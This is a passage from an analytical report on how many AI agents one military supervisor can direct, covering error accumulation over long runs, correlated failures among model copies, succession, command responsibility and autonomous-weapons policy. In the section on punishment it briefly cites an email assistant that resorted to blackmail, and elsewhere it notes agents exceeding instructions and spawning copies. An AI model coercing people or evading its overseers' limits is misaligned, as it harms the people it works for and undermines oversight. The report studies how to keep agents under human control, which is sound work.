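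These were office tasks, and intelligence work under fire could be easier or harder for the same models. The tasks also show how quickly the need for correction can disappear. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and that Epoch now partly automates that step. When a model becomes good enough at a task, so do all its copies, whereas an army has to train each recruit to standard.

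### Performance over long runs

A few hours into a shift, a human analyst has learned the situation and often needs less direction until fatigue sets in. An agent doesn't tire, but its work can get worse as a run goes on. Its context fills with documents, tool results and its own earlier conclusions, and it may build on an early mistake.

Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it will complete a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects them. Real agents can notice and correct a mistake, but one early misreading can also cause many later mistakes.

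*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how AI agents fail. Studies of long tasks repeatedly find that agents fail because small mistakes and changes of strategy accumulate, and seldom because of a single wrong answer. Agents can also drift from an assigned goal in long contexts or under pressure. When researchers change the goal partway through a conversation, even agents with high overall success can recover poorly or take a long time to adapt. For a commander whose orders change several times a day, that weakness could matter more than the agent's average score.

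Software developers report mixed experiences with long agent runs. In the discussions that Park and colleagues analyzed, one developer complained of "scope drift over long sessions", in which an agent built on its own assumptions through successive fixes. Another reported that good planning let agents run for days and return clean code. These are anecdotes from people with different projects and tools, but they suggest that run length is only part of the problem and that a precise goal helps.

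Developers respond to drift by dividing work into smaller pieces or giving the agent a cleaner context. Supervisors can then end up repeating some of the briefing that long runs were supposed to save. If every agent needs a three-minute handover each hour, 20 agents take up all of a supervisor's time. Some developers avoid this with software that restates the goal at every prompt, so the supervisor writes the goal once and rewrites it only when the orders change.

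### Why test results go out of date

Leaders check people less as they learn what those people can do. A supervisor of agents can learn much of this from tests, and needs to learn it for each kind of agent rather than each copy. But when an operator updates a model, every copy changes at once, and what the supervisor had learned about its behavior may no longer hold. By comparison, a commander whose lieutenant moves to another post has to get to know only one new person.

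Epoch's trials show how soon this can happen. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same average score, but in the November round their successors were 17 points apart. The two rounds may not have been equally hard, but the gap is large enough that October's conclusion that the models needed about the same amount of correction was a poor guide a few weeks later. But unlike a commander with a new lieutenant, the supervisor can give the new version all the old tests before it does any real work.

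Keeping the old version would avoid a sudden change but would miss improvements, and the test results would still not stay valid indefinitely. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods assume a passed test remains informative until someone formally changes the system. This assumption can fail for an agent even when its model stays the same, because its behavior also depends on its prompts, tools, operating rules and stored memory.

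An agent that maintains a picture of activity at sea from one watch to the next illustrates the problem. It hands over its own inferences along with the original observations, without marking which is which, so an officer who takes over the watch can't tell how much of the picture comes from observation. With its accumulated memory, the agent now behaves differently from the one that passed the tests, but its version number is the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing its memory would restore the tested configuration but defeat the purpose of having an agent that remembers.

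Memory also makes copies less interchangeable. Two copies that have spent a month with different battalions have different records and may respond differently to the same order. Their supervisor then has to get to know each one, much as the Marine Corps expects with Marines of the same grade. Erasing the memories makes the copies alike again, but each then needs a longer briefing. The supervisor can therefore save time on getting to know the agents or on briefing them, but will find it hard to save fully on both.

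Richard and colleagues suggest running an agent repeatedly on the same task, with the same model version, tools and starting memory, to measure how much its behavior normally varies. Operators can then watch for behavior outside that range. Where testing leaves doubt, they want a named owner for the remaining uncertainty and defined conditions under which the test evidence is no longer valid. Their argument relies on a review and invented military scenarios. They identify ways that evidence can become outdated, but don't estimate how quickly this happens in a working headquarters.

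Repeating tests can take a lot of work. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that play games, where results go out of date as models, prompts and the games' software change. If every model has to play every other, ten models make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Lanctot's system concentrates on pairs whose ranking is still uncertain, which cut the number of matches by about 62% in the eight games for which the count is reliable. The amount of testing depends on the number of different models, so running a thousand copies of one model adds no pairs.

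### How the costs grow with the number of agents

A leader with ten hours a week could coach five recruits for two hours each. A supervisor of agents with the same ten hours might spend six on shared instructions and tests, however many agents there are, and 15 minutes briefing each agent. The remaining four hours would be enough to brief 16 agents. These figures are invented and leave out the time spent reviewing output, but they show how the limit changes. Two agents would take six and a half hours and two recruits would take four, so a small team of agents can be more work than a small team of people.

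A new model version could raise the shared work to nine hours for a week or two. The supervisor would have time to brief only four agents until the tests were finished. Someone who had set a permanent span of 16 based on the quiet weeks would have to leave 12 agents idle or let them work without proper briefings.

An army could have one specialist unit, rather than each supervisor, test each version and maintain the common instructions. The supervisor would then have all ten hours for briefing, which would raise the limit to 40 agents. Armies already do something similar when they send recruits to a training school before assigning them to a unit. But the specialists can test only what the agents have in common, so once agents begin to keep memories of their own battalion, someone in that battalion has to notice how they have changed.

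## Replacing leaders who fall

A squad whose leader dies in a firefight may have only seconds to find another. Armies therefore establish a succession of command, the order in which others take over if a leader is killed, wounded, absent or removed. Narrow spans make succession easier because they create many junior leaders, who get practice at a job similar to the one above theirs. In an eleven-person squad, for example, the squad leader may direct two fire team leaders, who each direct four soldiers. If the squad leader falls, a team leader who already gives orders under fire can take over. If the squad leader had directed all ten soldiers directly, the successor might never have led anyone.

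The number of leaders also matters. In the earlier example of a force of 125 units, killing three leaders removes about a tenth of the 31 leaders if spans are narrow, and half of the six if they are wide. Junior leaders can also keep their own groups fighting before anyone replaces the senior leader. Under the US infantry drill regulations of 1919, quoted in Hashim's *Development of the Squad* (2000), squad leaders normally passed on orders and kept their squads in position, but they were to lead on their own initiative once their superiors could no longer control the units.

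### How armies prepare successors

Under U.S. Army doctrine (paragraphs 4-12 and 4-13), the second in command normally takes over when a commander can no longer serve. At brigade level and below, the second in command is normally the executive officer, the commander's principal assistant. At higher levels, a deputy may be junior to the commanders of subordinate units. In that case, the operations order sets out the succession, and the deputy commands until the chosen successor takes over. Seconds in command must be ready at any time, so commanders have to tell them of any change of intent and continually train them to command at that level.

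None of this requires a narrow span, because an executive officer works beside the commander and doesn't lead one of the subordinate units. Span could still affect the quality of the candidates, because a force with more small units has more posts where future executive officers can learn to command.

A rifle squad has no executive officer, so its next leader has to come from the subordinates. In *Critical Combat Performances, Knowledges, and Skills*, a study requested by the Army Infantry School, Brown and Kelly (1969) state that the senior fire team leader must be ready to lead the squad immediately. They also state that the squad leader must train at least two replacements for each key leader, for example by preparing both team leaders to run the squad. The study did not represent official Army policy, but it drew on earlier papers that the school's instructors had reviewed.

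Training two successors instead of one makes it less likely that a squad will lose everyone prepared to lead it. Hashim reports that infantry squads have historically lost about 30% of their strength on average. If each person has a 30% chance of becoming a casualty, independently of the others, a leader and one trained successor both fall 9% of the time, while a leader and two trained successors all fall 2.7% of the time. The risk is higher if they stay close together, because one shell can hit all three. The benefit depends on the number of successors trained, and a leader with a wide span can also train two.

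The US Army trained successors before it had fire teams. *Organising Infantry Part 2* (Long, 2015) describes the squad of 1921, in which a corporal had a span of seven privates and the senior private was trained to take over. But the senior private lacked a fire team leader's daily practice in command. S. L. A. Marshall, whose figures on soldiers' firing were probably a guess, saw the post of fire team leader as a training ground for squad leaders, according to *Enhancing Combat Effectiveness* (Karcher, 2002).

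Some evidence suggests that trained successors were scarce in the Second World War. Three junior officers told a postwar conference that most squad leaders, especially the replacements, lacked the training to have part of a squad fire while the rest advanced. This shows that designating a successor isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a narrower span would have produced better successors. The squad trials that Karcher reviews compared squad sizes, weapons and structures, but didn't test whether successors who had led a fire team did better than those who had only trained for the job.

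### Why casualties can favor larger groups

At the 1946 Infantry Conference at Fort Benning, Georgia, combat veterans reviewed how American infantry had fought in World War II. They wanted to replace the Army's twelve-man squad, which had proved hard to control. The responsible committee voted 15 to 12 for a squad of nine, because the majority believed one man could control at most eight others. The minority wanted squads of seven, with a section leader above each pair of squads.

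The conference also considered dividing squads into four-man fire teams, as the Marine Corps did, but rejected the idea. In Long's account, the veterans thought a few losses would force a squad to merge its teams or stop using them in the middle of a confusing fight. A nine-man squad under one leader could take several casualties and carry on. Expecting casualties can therefore make an army want larger groups, with a wider span of control at the lowest level, as well as more junior leaders.

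Later trials measured this weakness. In 1961 the Army tested squads of different sizes and weapons in California. Karcher reports that a nine-man squad with two four-man teams had to reorganize into a single group after one or two casualties. The Army's studies put the breaking point at seven or eight men. By Karcher's calculation, a nine-man squad reaches it after two losses (22%), while an eleven-man squad can take four (36%). With average losses of 30%, the smaller squad would be down to about six men and the larger one to about eight.

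Reorganizing can also widen the leader's span when the leader is least able to handle it. A squad leader with two working fire teams gives orders to two people. Karcher notes that once the teams have merged, the same leader may have to direct six or seven during the fight that caused the losses.

It is uncertain how many people a squad can lose before it has to give up its fire teams. In Hashim's account of the 1961 trial, the testers thought a squad with fire teams needed at least ten men and three noncommissioned officers, so an eleven-man squad could lose only one person. Hashim also reports that squads in Vietnam always dropped their fire teams when they fell below nine men. The Marines reached a different view during the Second World War. In trials at Camp Pendleton, California, which drew on lessons from fighting in the Pacific, they found that three teams of four absorbed casualties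 better than two other arrangements.

Long and Karcher draw opposite conclusions from much the same record. Long thinks it shows the veterans of 1946 were right, and would abolish permanent fire teams and put the squad under a leader and a deputy. Karcher would keep the teams and enlarge the squad to eleven. They agree that very small teams stop functioning when they take losses. The succession argument therefore supports having several people ready to lead, in groups large enough to lose a few members, but not making groups as small as possible.

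### Restarting a lost agent

Suppose a shell destroys the computer running one of the intelligence officer's report-reading agents. The officer can start the same model on another machine, load the saved instructions and records, and give it the next report. The officer doesn't need a reserve of juniors already trained in the job. For the agents, then, this reason for a narrow span fails the substitution test.

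The restart has to restore more than the agent's model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) lists the parts of an agent's complete configuration as its model, instructions, memory, tools, harness logic and interaction history. An agent restarted with its instructions but without its history may repeat work, such as by sending a second ambulance to a casualty the first has already collected.

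Army staffs already keep a similar record for human commanders, called a running estimate, which covers facts, assumptions, the state of friendly forces, enemy activity, civilian matters and the staff's conclusions. An agent's saved record could use the same headings and add a log of every action the agent has taken or requested. If software saves this record every ten minutes, suddenly losing the agent destroys five minutes of work on average and ten at worst. That may not matter for an agent summarizing last week's reports, but five minutes is a long gap for one tracking incoming aircraft.

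Restarting depends on four things that an enemy can attack:

- a spare machine able to run the model;
- power for that machine;
- a network link to the supervisor and to the sources that the agent reads;
- an up-to-date record stored somewhere other than the lost machine.

Under Army doctrine, commanders should expect degraded networks. Units plan a primary, alternate, contingency and emergency method of communication, and check that no backup depends on the method it replaces. The same check applies to agents. A second server is little use if it runs on the same generator as the first, and a record saved on a distant server can't be reached when the link fails. The Army also wants soldiers to be able to use paper maps and manual reports when automated systems fail. A headquarters that has replaced most of its analysts with agents may have too few people left to work this way.

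These conditions call for spare equipment and some trained people, but they don't limit how many agents one supervisor can direct. One spare machine can cover forty agents if they fail one at a time, but it is much less useful if they all fail together. A restart won't help if a misleading report caused the agent to stop, because the new copy will read the same report.

### Copies that go wrong together

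Suppose five subordinates receive the same report, and each has a 10% chance of misreading it. All five will misread it once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵) if their mistakes are independent, but once in ten if they are copies that always fail together.

| Result | Five independent subordinates | Five copies that always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody misreads the report | 59% | 90% |
| At least one misreads it | 41% | 10% |
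| At least three misread it | 0.9% | 10% |
| All five misread it | 0.001% | 10% |
| Average number of misreadings | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The copies give the supervisor more cases with no mistakes than independent readers would. But when one copy is wrong, they all are, so no correct answer is left to expose the error. Adding more copies doesn't help. Seven independent readers would all be wrong in one case in ten million, while seven copies would all be wrong in one case in ten.

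Researchers have measured how far language models are from these extremes, mostly by giving different models the same questions. One useful summary is the effective number of independent judgments, which is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) for *n* models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ. Five models count as five judgments if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.52 among five models that judged software packages, so together they gave as much information as 1.6 independent evaluations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.39 among nine models, which mostly judged how one sentence bears on another. The nine counted as roughly two independent votes, and the last four added only 0.22 of a vote. At that correlation, an unlimited number of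 models would count as no more than about 2.6 independent votes.

Language models' errors on a test of Colombian law were only partly independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement is chance, since a multiple-choice question has few wrong answers. All 15 failed together on about 1.6% of questions. If their errors had been independent, and each model had been right only half the time, this would have happened about once in 33,000 questions. If their errors had overlapped as much as possible, all 15 would have failed together on 9.5%, the error rate of the best model.

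At least one model was therefore right on 98.4% of the questions, but a supervisor wouldn't know which one to believe. A majority vote among the 15 was right on 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Voting can do better when the models' mistakes differ more. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which agents wrote several versions of the same program. Voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

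Models from the same family tend to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related models from Meta gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although nobody has publicly reported a direct relationship between them. A different brand name is therefore weak evidence that a model will judge differently. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so better agents may make fewer mistakes but share more of the ones they make.

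Some pairs of models share fewer failures than others. Tieman and Markou ran 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. Among the cases where at least one model in a pair was wrong, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. On a set of difficult science questions, the rate ranged from 2% to 47% across four pairs chosen to illustrate the range. They also compared the models' writing on unrelated prompts, using a compression program to detect shared patterns. After they corrected for chance, shared failure was about half as common in the pairs with the most different writing as in the most similar pairs. An operator could use such a comparison to pick a backup model, though even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance predicts.

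These studies mostly compare different models, so they probably understate the problem for copies of the same model. Random variation can still lead two copies to different answers, and copies with separate tasks won't all receive the same misleading report. But they do share their instructions, so one wrong sentence from an officer can mislead all fifty agents, just as one sentence about fuel trucks can correct them.

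Another copy of the same model is a good replacement for an agent that has lost its computer, but a poor one for an agent that has misunderstood its task. A commander who relieves a captain for bad judgment gets a successor with a different history, who may see the mistake. To have a similar chance of catching it, a supervisor of agents needs a different model in reserve, or a person who can do the task. A reserve model needs separate testing, which takes time, but one can serve a large group of agents.

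### When the human supervisor falls

Copying agents does not replace the officer who directs them. If that officer dies, forty agents may keep following the last orders, and their questions will go unanswered. Making one agent the leader of the others would let some of the work continue, but the officer's post would still be empty.

Replacing human subordinates with agents can make this problem worse. When a squad leader falls, the squad has team leaders who know the mission and have led people. When an officer with five human analysts falls, the senior analyst can at least take over the desk. An officer whose analysts are all agents has no human subordinate who can take over. Narrowing the span wouldn't help, because five agents provide no more human successors than forty do. The need for a trained successor still holds under the substitution test, but it is now a reason to appoint a human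 second in command rather than to limit the number of subordinates.

Such a force must also find another way to train its supervisors, because with fewer junior posts, fewer people get early practice in command. An instructor could partly make up for this by having trainees run a past operation many times with copies of the agents. This would teach them to manage agents under time pressure but not to lead frightened people, and a successor in a mixed team needs to do both.

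The successor's first task is to find out what there is to command. Brown and Kelly have a new squad leader learn who the soldiers are, what they can do and how the squad is organized, and then check its weapons, equipment and supplies. Someone taking over agents needs comparable information:

- which agents are running, with which models and tools, and what each is trying to do;
- what each agent may do without asking, and which requests are waiting for an answer;
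- which faults earlier tests or mistakes have revealed;
- how to stop an agent, and the passwords or keys needed to give it orders.

Software can keep most of this up to date. It can't record what the dead officer thought but hadn't yet written down, such as a growing suspicion that the enemy was faking its radio traffic. This is why the U.S. Army wants commanders to tell their seconds-in-command when their view of the operation changes, as well as when their orders do. A newcomer will also find it harder to tell the agents' guesses from their observations than someone who had followed the situation as it developed.

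The need for a successor to take over could limit how many agents a supervisor can have. Suppose the successor has ten minutes before the next decision and needs 30 seconds to understand each agent's situation. That is enough time for 20 agents with separate tasks. Agents with uniform tasks might need only one summary for the whole group, and a second in command who has followed the work all day might need only the last few changes. This limit comes from the successor's time and knowledge, so it counts as a supervisor limit.

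A headquarters can test its arrangements for replacing a commander while the commander sleeps. Army doctrine tells commanders to include a handover to the second in command in their sleep plans, because tired people judge badly. If the second can direct the agents through the night without waking the commander, the records and briefings are probably good enough for a sudden loss too. If the second has to wake the commander to ask what an agent is doing or why, the records and briefings have a gap that the commander can still fill.

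## Personal accountability

Whoever takes over from a fallen commander must also answer for what the unit does next, including acts they neither order nor see. Armies and emergency services call this accountability, but they use the same word for two other things. A soldier who shoots a prisoner is accountable in the sense that a court can convict and punish them. A fire captain has accountability for a crew when they know where every member is and whether each is safe.

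Disciplining subordinates, counting them, and answering for their conduct could each be a reason for a narrow span. Investigating and punishing people takes a leader's time, and counting 25 people takes longer than counting five. A leader also cannot honestly answer for conduct they had no chance to notice.

The U.S. Army's paragraph on the chain of command (4-79) adds that the chain spreads responsibility broadly through the force. Narrow spans help because they create more leaders, but the paragraph doesn't say how many are enough, so it can't be used by itself to set a span.

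### Blame and punishment

The threat of punishment deters soldiers only if they expect someone to notice the offense, and a leader with many subordinates notices less of what each one does. After an offense, the leader has to find out who did it, hear that person's side and choose a fair penalty. All of this is easier when the leader knows the soldiers.

Formal disciplinary cases are fairly uncommon. *Improved AF Squadron Command Structure for Leadership, Accountability, and Efficiency* (Lancaster, 2011) reports 6,709 nonjudicial punishments in the US Air Force in 2010. These are penalties that commanders impose for minor offenses without a court-martial. The Air Force had roughly 330,000 people on active duty, or about 50 for every case, so a squadron of 700 could expect about 14 cases a year. Informal warnings also take time, but it is hard to justify a limit of seven subordinates on the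 basis of 14 cases a year.

Most of this work disappears with agents. An operator can stop an agent, erase its memory or withdraw its passwords, and any of these may prevent further harm. But the agent has no pay, rank or liberty to lose. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that economists' theory of delegation assumes a subordinate with separate interests, which an employer can bring into line through incentives. They don't think this assumption carries over to AI. An agent may have picked up tendencies that conflict with its instructions, but it isn't bargaining for better terms.

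Threats can still affect a model's behavior, though not reliably for the better, as the email assistant's blackmail showed. Correcting the instructions that all copies share is a better remedy than punishing one copy to deter the others, and it doesn't require a separate hearing for each copy. Punishment therefore fails the substitution test as a reason for a narrow span of control.

Replacing people who can face punishment with AI models removes a safeguard. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a soldier who carries out a manifestly unlawful order can't use the order as a defense. Soldiers therefore have a legal reason to refuse, as well as a moral one. When American troops were killing Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in 1968, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, and later reported the killings.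 An AI model may also refuse an order, but copies of one model will tend to all accept or all refuse it, so forty copies provide far fewer than forty separate chances of an objection.

### Head counts

Emergency services connect accountability with span more directly than the Army does. The 2017 edition of the National Incident Management System lists six principles of accountability:

- checking in and out of the incident;
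- following the incident action plan;
- having one supervisor per person;
- taking personal responsibility;
- keeping a manageable span of control;
- tracking resources.

Span of control affects how quickly a supervisor can account for everyone after part of a burning building collapses. If the supervisor calls each firefighter by radio and each answer takes ten seconds, a crew of five takes 50 seconds and a crew of 25 takes more than four minutes. If the 25 work in five crews, each with a leader, the leaders can all count their crews at the same time in 50 seconds and then report to the supervisor in another 50. The whole count takes 100 seconds, provided the crews don't have to share one radio channel.

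Software agents don't need to be rescued from a burning building, so a head count of them is just an inventory of which ones are running, where, and with what permissions. Software can produce that list as quickly for forty agents as for five, so the head count no longer limits the span of control. The count still protects lives when agents control machines that move among people, because firefighters need to know where a robot is before they step into its path.

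A missing agent can also be dangerous, since it may keep its passwords and go on acting. Agents can create other agents, so their number may grow even if the supervisor starts no new ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that records every new copy and links it to the agent that created it. A copy could never have wider permissions than its creator, and withdrawing the creator's authority would cancel that of every agent beneath it. The register wouldn't stop someone from running a freely downloadable model on unregistered hardware, but it would let registered businesses and agencies refuse to deal with that copy.

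### Answering for a whole squadron

Lancaster, an Air Force officer who had commanded squadrons of 600 and 1,900 people, thought that span of control left out much of a commander's burden. A squadron commander directly supervises only a few people but is responsible for the morale, welfare and discipline of every member, and answers for what each of them does. Lancaster called the total number of people under a commander the "span of command."

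The Air Force did not accurately count the people under its commanders. Its manpower agency credited one squadron at Ramstein, Germany, with 752 people when it had about 2,000, partly because the rules counted three contractors as one position and left out some civilian employees. The Air Force required only 35 people for a squadron. Lancaster thought it made no sense to hold the commander of 700 people to the same standard as an officer of equal rank who commanded 38.

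Lancaster proposed giving more authority to flight commanders, who lead the parts of a squadron. Unlike company commanders in the Army and Marine Corps, they had no power to punish. With limited powers to punish, they could have handled about 97% of the Air Force's cases in 2010. As a second lieutenant, Lancaster had authority to punish members of a 700-person maintenance squadron but no part in supervising their work. The more experienced flight commanders who did supervise it had no such authority.

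The paper relies on Lancaster's own experience and comments from a few officers. The officers agreed that company commanders were essential, but none had tested a large unit with and without these leaders. The Air Force kept no record of why it removed squadron commanders, so Lancaster couldn't check whether those with large squadrons failed more often.

Even if Lancaster is right, the argument supports having intermediate leaders with real authority more than it supports any particular span. A commander with 700 people and five flight commanders has a span of five but still answers for 700. Narrowing a span leaves that total unchanged but adds leaders who each know some of the people well and can answer for them too.

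Replacing human subordinates with agents would end a commander's duties concerning morale and welfare, but the commander would still have to answer for what the agents do. If an agent passes on the wrong coordinates and a shell hits a school, investigators will ask who deployed the agent and what that person did to prevent the mistake.

Accountability may also fall on fewer people. In the earlier example of 125 units with narrow spans, an investigation into one unit could reach its members and three levels of leaders above them. If one officer directs 125 agents, an investigation can reach only that officer and the people who built, tested or approved the agents. Fewer people would also have had a chance to notice the problem. But a long chain of command doesn't guarantee that many people will be held accountable. The Army charged 26 soldiers over My Lai and its cover-up, and courts-martial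 convicted only one, Lieutenant William Calley.

### What command responsibility requires

Command responsibility is the legal liability of a superior who fails to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their effective control. Prosecutors don't need to prove that the superior ordered the crimes. Under the Rome Statute, they must show that the commander had effective control, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or punish them.

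This rule is hard to apply to AI agents because it assumes that a subordinate committed a crime. Crimes normally require a guilty state of mind, and no court treats an AI agent as a person who can have one. If an agent attacks a bus because it mistook it for a military truck, there may be no crime that the commander could have prevented. The commander could still be guilty of a separate offense, for example by ordering the attack while knowing that the agent couldn't tell buses from trucks. Even where the rule doesn't strictly apply, its elements help show what people can fairly expect of someone who directs agents.

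The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined **effective control** as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes, whatever the commander's formal rank. A person has similar control over AI agents if they can stop the agents, change their orders and withdraw their permissions. One command can stop forty agents as quickly as four, so a wide span need not weaken this control. A broken radio link weakens it, as does a contract that lets only the supplier change how the model works.

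Courts have disagreed about how much a commander must know to be held responsible for subordinates' crimes. At the court-martial of Captain Ernest Medina, who commanded Calley's company, the judge told the jury that Medina was responsible only if he had actually known of the killings, and the jury acquitted him. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only that a superior had reason to know. Available information that was alarming met this standard, even if the superior had never read it.

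The difference between the two standards matters for agents because software can record everything they do. Forty agents that each write 300 log entries an hour produce 12,000 an hour, or more than three a second, which is more than anyone can read. Unread logs would help the officer's defense under the standard in Medina's trial, but under the tribunal's standard they could count against the officer if they contained a clear warning. A known fault in one agent would also give the officer reason to suspect other copies of it.

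**Failure to prevent or punish.** In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the limits he faced as a remote commander with troops in another country. An officer whose agents operate far away could make a similar argument, although many reasonable measures, such as testing the agents and restricting where they may act, come before an operation, especially if an approval during it would have to come within seconds. Since the officer cannot punish an agent afterward, the remaining duties would be to keep the records, investigate, and report any people whose carelessness contributed.

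These elements don't set a maximum number of subordinates. A general can bear command responsibility for 15,000 soldiers. But if an officer who can properly check ten agents accepts forty and does nothing to make up the difference, accepting that many could itself be a failure. The law would then limit the span according to the officer's capacity to supervise, which is a supervisor-side reason.

### Rules on autonomous weapons

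The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The department must design such weapons so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not require a person to approve each target, so a commander might exercise this judgment by choosing the area, time and kinds of target for a whole group of weapons. It sets no maximum number of weapons per operator.

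The policy dates from 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists its most recent update as January 2023. On June 5, 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, the reviews should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The deadline passed in early September, and in November Blycha and colleagues found no public evidence that the Pentagon had met it.

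An update could also change which agents the policy covers. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system even without the drone that carries the explosive. If the Pentagon agreed, the weapons policy would cover some agents in a headquarters. It probably would not cover an agent that only summarizes reports for an intelligence officer, but it might cover one that turns those reports into a list of targets to attack.

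Congress is considering its own rules. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep lethal force under human authority. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026), published in July, reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though the panel's approval doesn't make them law.

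The Pentagon is preparing to use many more drones. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan to bring the services' scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters, which should begin operating by October 2027. The plan includes new career fields for robotics, so the services will have to decide what people in those jobs supervise and what they are accountable for.

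In 2019, governments meeting under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, affirmed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They also affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate the others. In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues still described the control of autonomous weapons as an unsolved problem.

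Australia's defense policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each function that uses AI, and a written record whenever that officer's duty passes to someone else. Because the duty is tied to a function, one officer could be responsible for it whether it uses five agents or five hundred.

### Who answers when nobody expected the harm

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. Their makers and operators can't fully predict what the machines will do, so he thought it unfair to hold either group responsible. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He rejected blaming the programmer, who may have warned about the risk; the commanding officer, who doesn't control the machine's choices; and the machine, which can't suffer punishment. Since Sparrow thinks a just war requires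 someone to answer for the deaths it causes, he concludes that using these weapons is wrong.

Neither argument supports a span of five. Matthias's responsibility gap arises even with a single unpredictable machine, and giving its operator fewer machines doesn't make it more predictable. If Sparrow is right, no fully autonomous weapons are permissible. His argument doesn't apply to agents that only sort reports for an officer who makes the decisions.

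Others think existing law can handle most of these cases. Australia's national AI plan relies mainly on laws that apply to any technology. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha and colleagues, who want new legal mechanisms, agree that an agent's unpredictability is a poor excuse. Courts ask whether a person could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. Anyone who deploys an agent knowing that agents sometimes exceed their instructions can foresee that it might do so.

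This answers Matthias well on who should pay compensation, but less well on who deserves prison, because criminal courts usually require more than ordinary carelessness. An army might therefore owe money to a victim's family even though no individual is guilty of a crime.

Baum and colleagues offer a moral version of no-fault responsibility. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She can't check each reply without losing the benefit of having an agent, so she sets rules in advance, decides what it must refer to her, and inspects its work afterward. If it reveals unpublished results to a journalist, she must answer for that even if her rules were sensible, because she had the chance to take precautions before it acted.

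A person could answer for any number of agents if responsibility doesn't require fault, but if it does, they can answer for no more than they had a fair chance to control. Much of the disagreement about spans of control is about whether to require fault. Responsibility without fault ensures that victims have someone to turn to, but an officer who must answer for a thousand agents regardless of care has less reason to be careful with any one of them, unless care also affects the penalty.

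Baum and colleagues don't think it is enough to name a responsible person on a form. The theory of control they build on also requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it. One person's understanding could cover a whole group of copies with the same instructions and tools, but forty agents with different memories would require more understanding.

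Madeleine Clare Elish warns of a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which is that a human operator can be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The title compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on operators' mistakes and gave less weight to the design of the systems they were using.

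An officer with forty agents could easily be blamed unfairly for their failures. Reducing the number to five would give the officer more time for each agent, but it still wouldn't be fair to blame the officer for a fault hidden in the model. It would be fairer to divide the blame according to who controlled what. Baum and colleagues trace failures to the writing of the rules, their translation into the system, the agent's compliance, or the later inspection, and different people may be responsible for each. The officer might be responsible for choosing the wrong mission, and a testing unit for missing a fault it should have found.

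### Making the organization pay

Another approach is to hold organizations liable. Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious violations of the laws of war by autonomous weapons, even when no individual is guilty. Liability sets no limit on the span of control, but it changes which span is cheapest, because additional supervisors cost money but reduce the damage the organization must pay for.

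| Supervisors | Agents each | Expected damage | Total cost if the organization pays for all damage | Total cost if it pays for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $500,000 | $600,000 | $350,000 |
| 2 | 20 | $350,000 | $550,000 | $375,000 |
| 4 | 10 | $300,000 | $700,000 | $550,000 |

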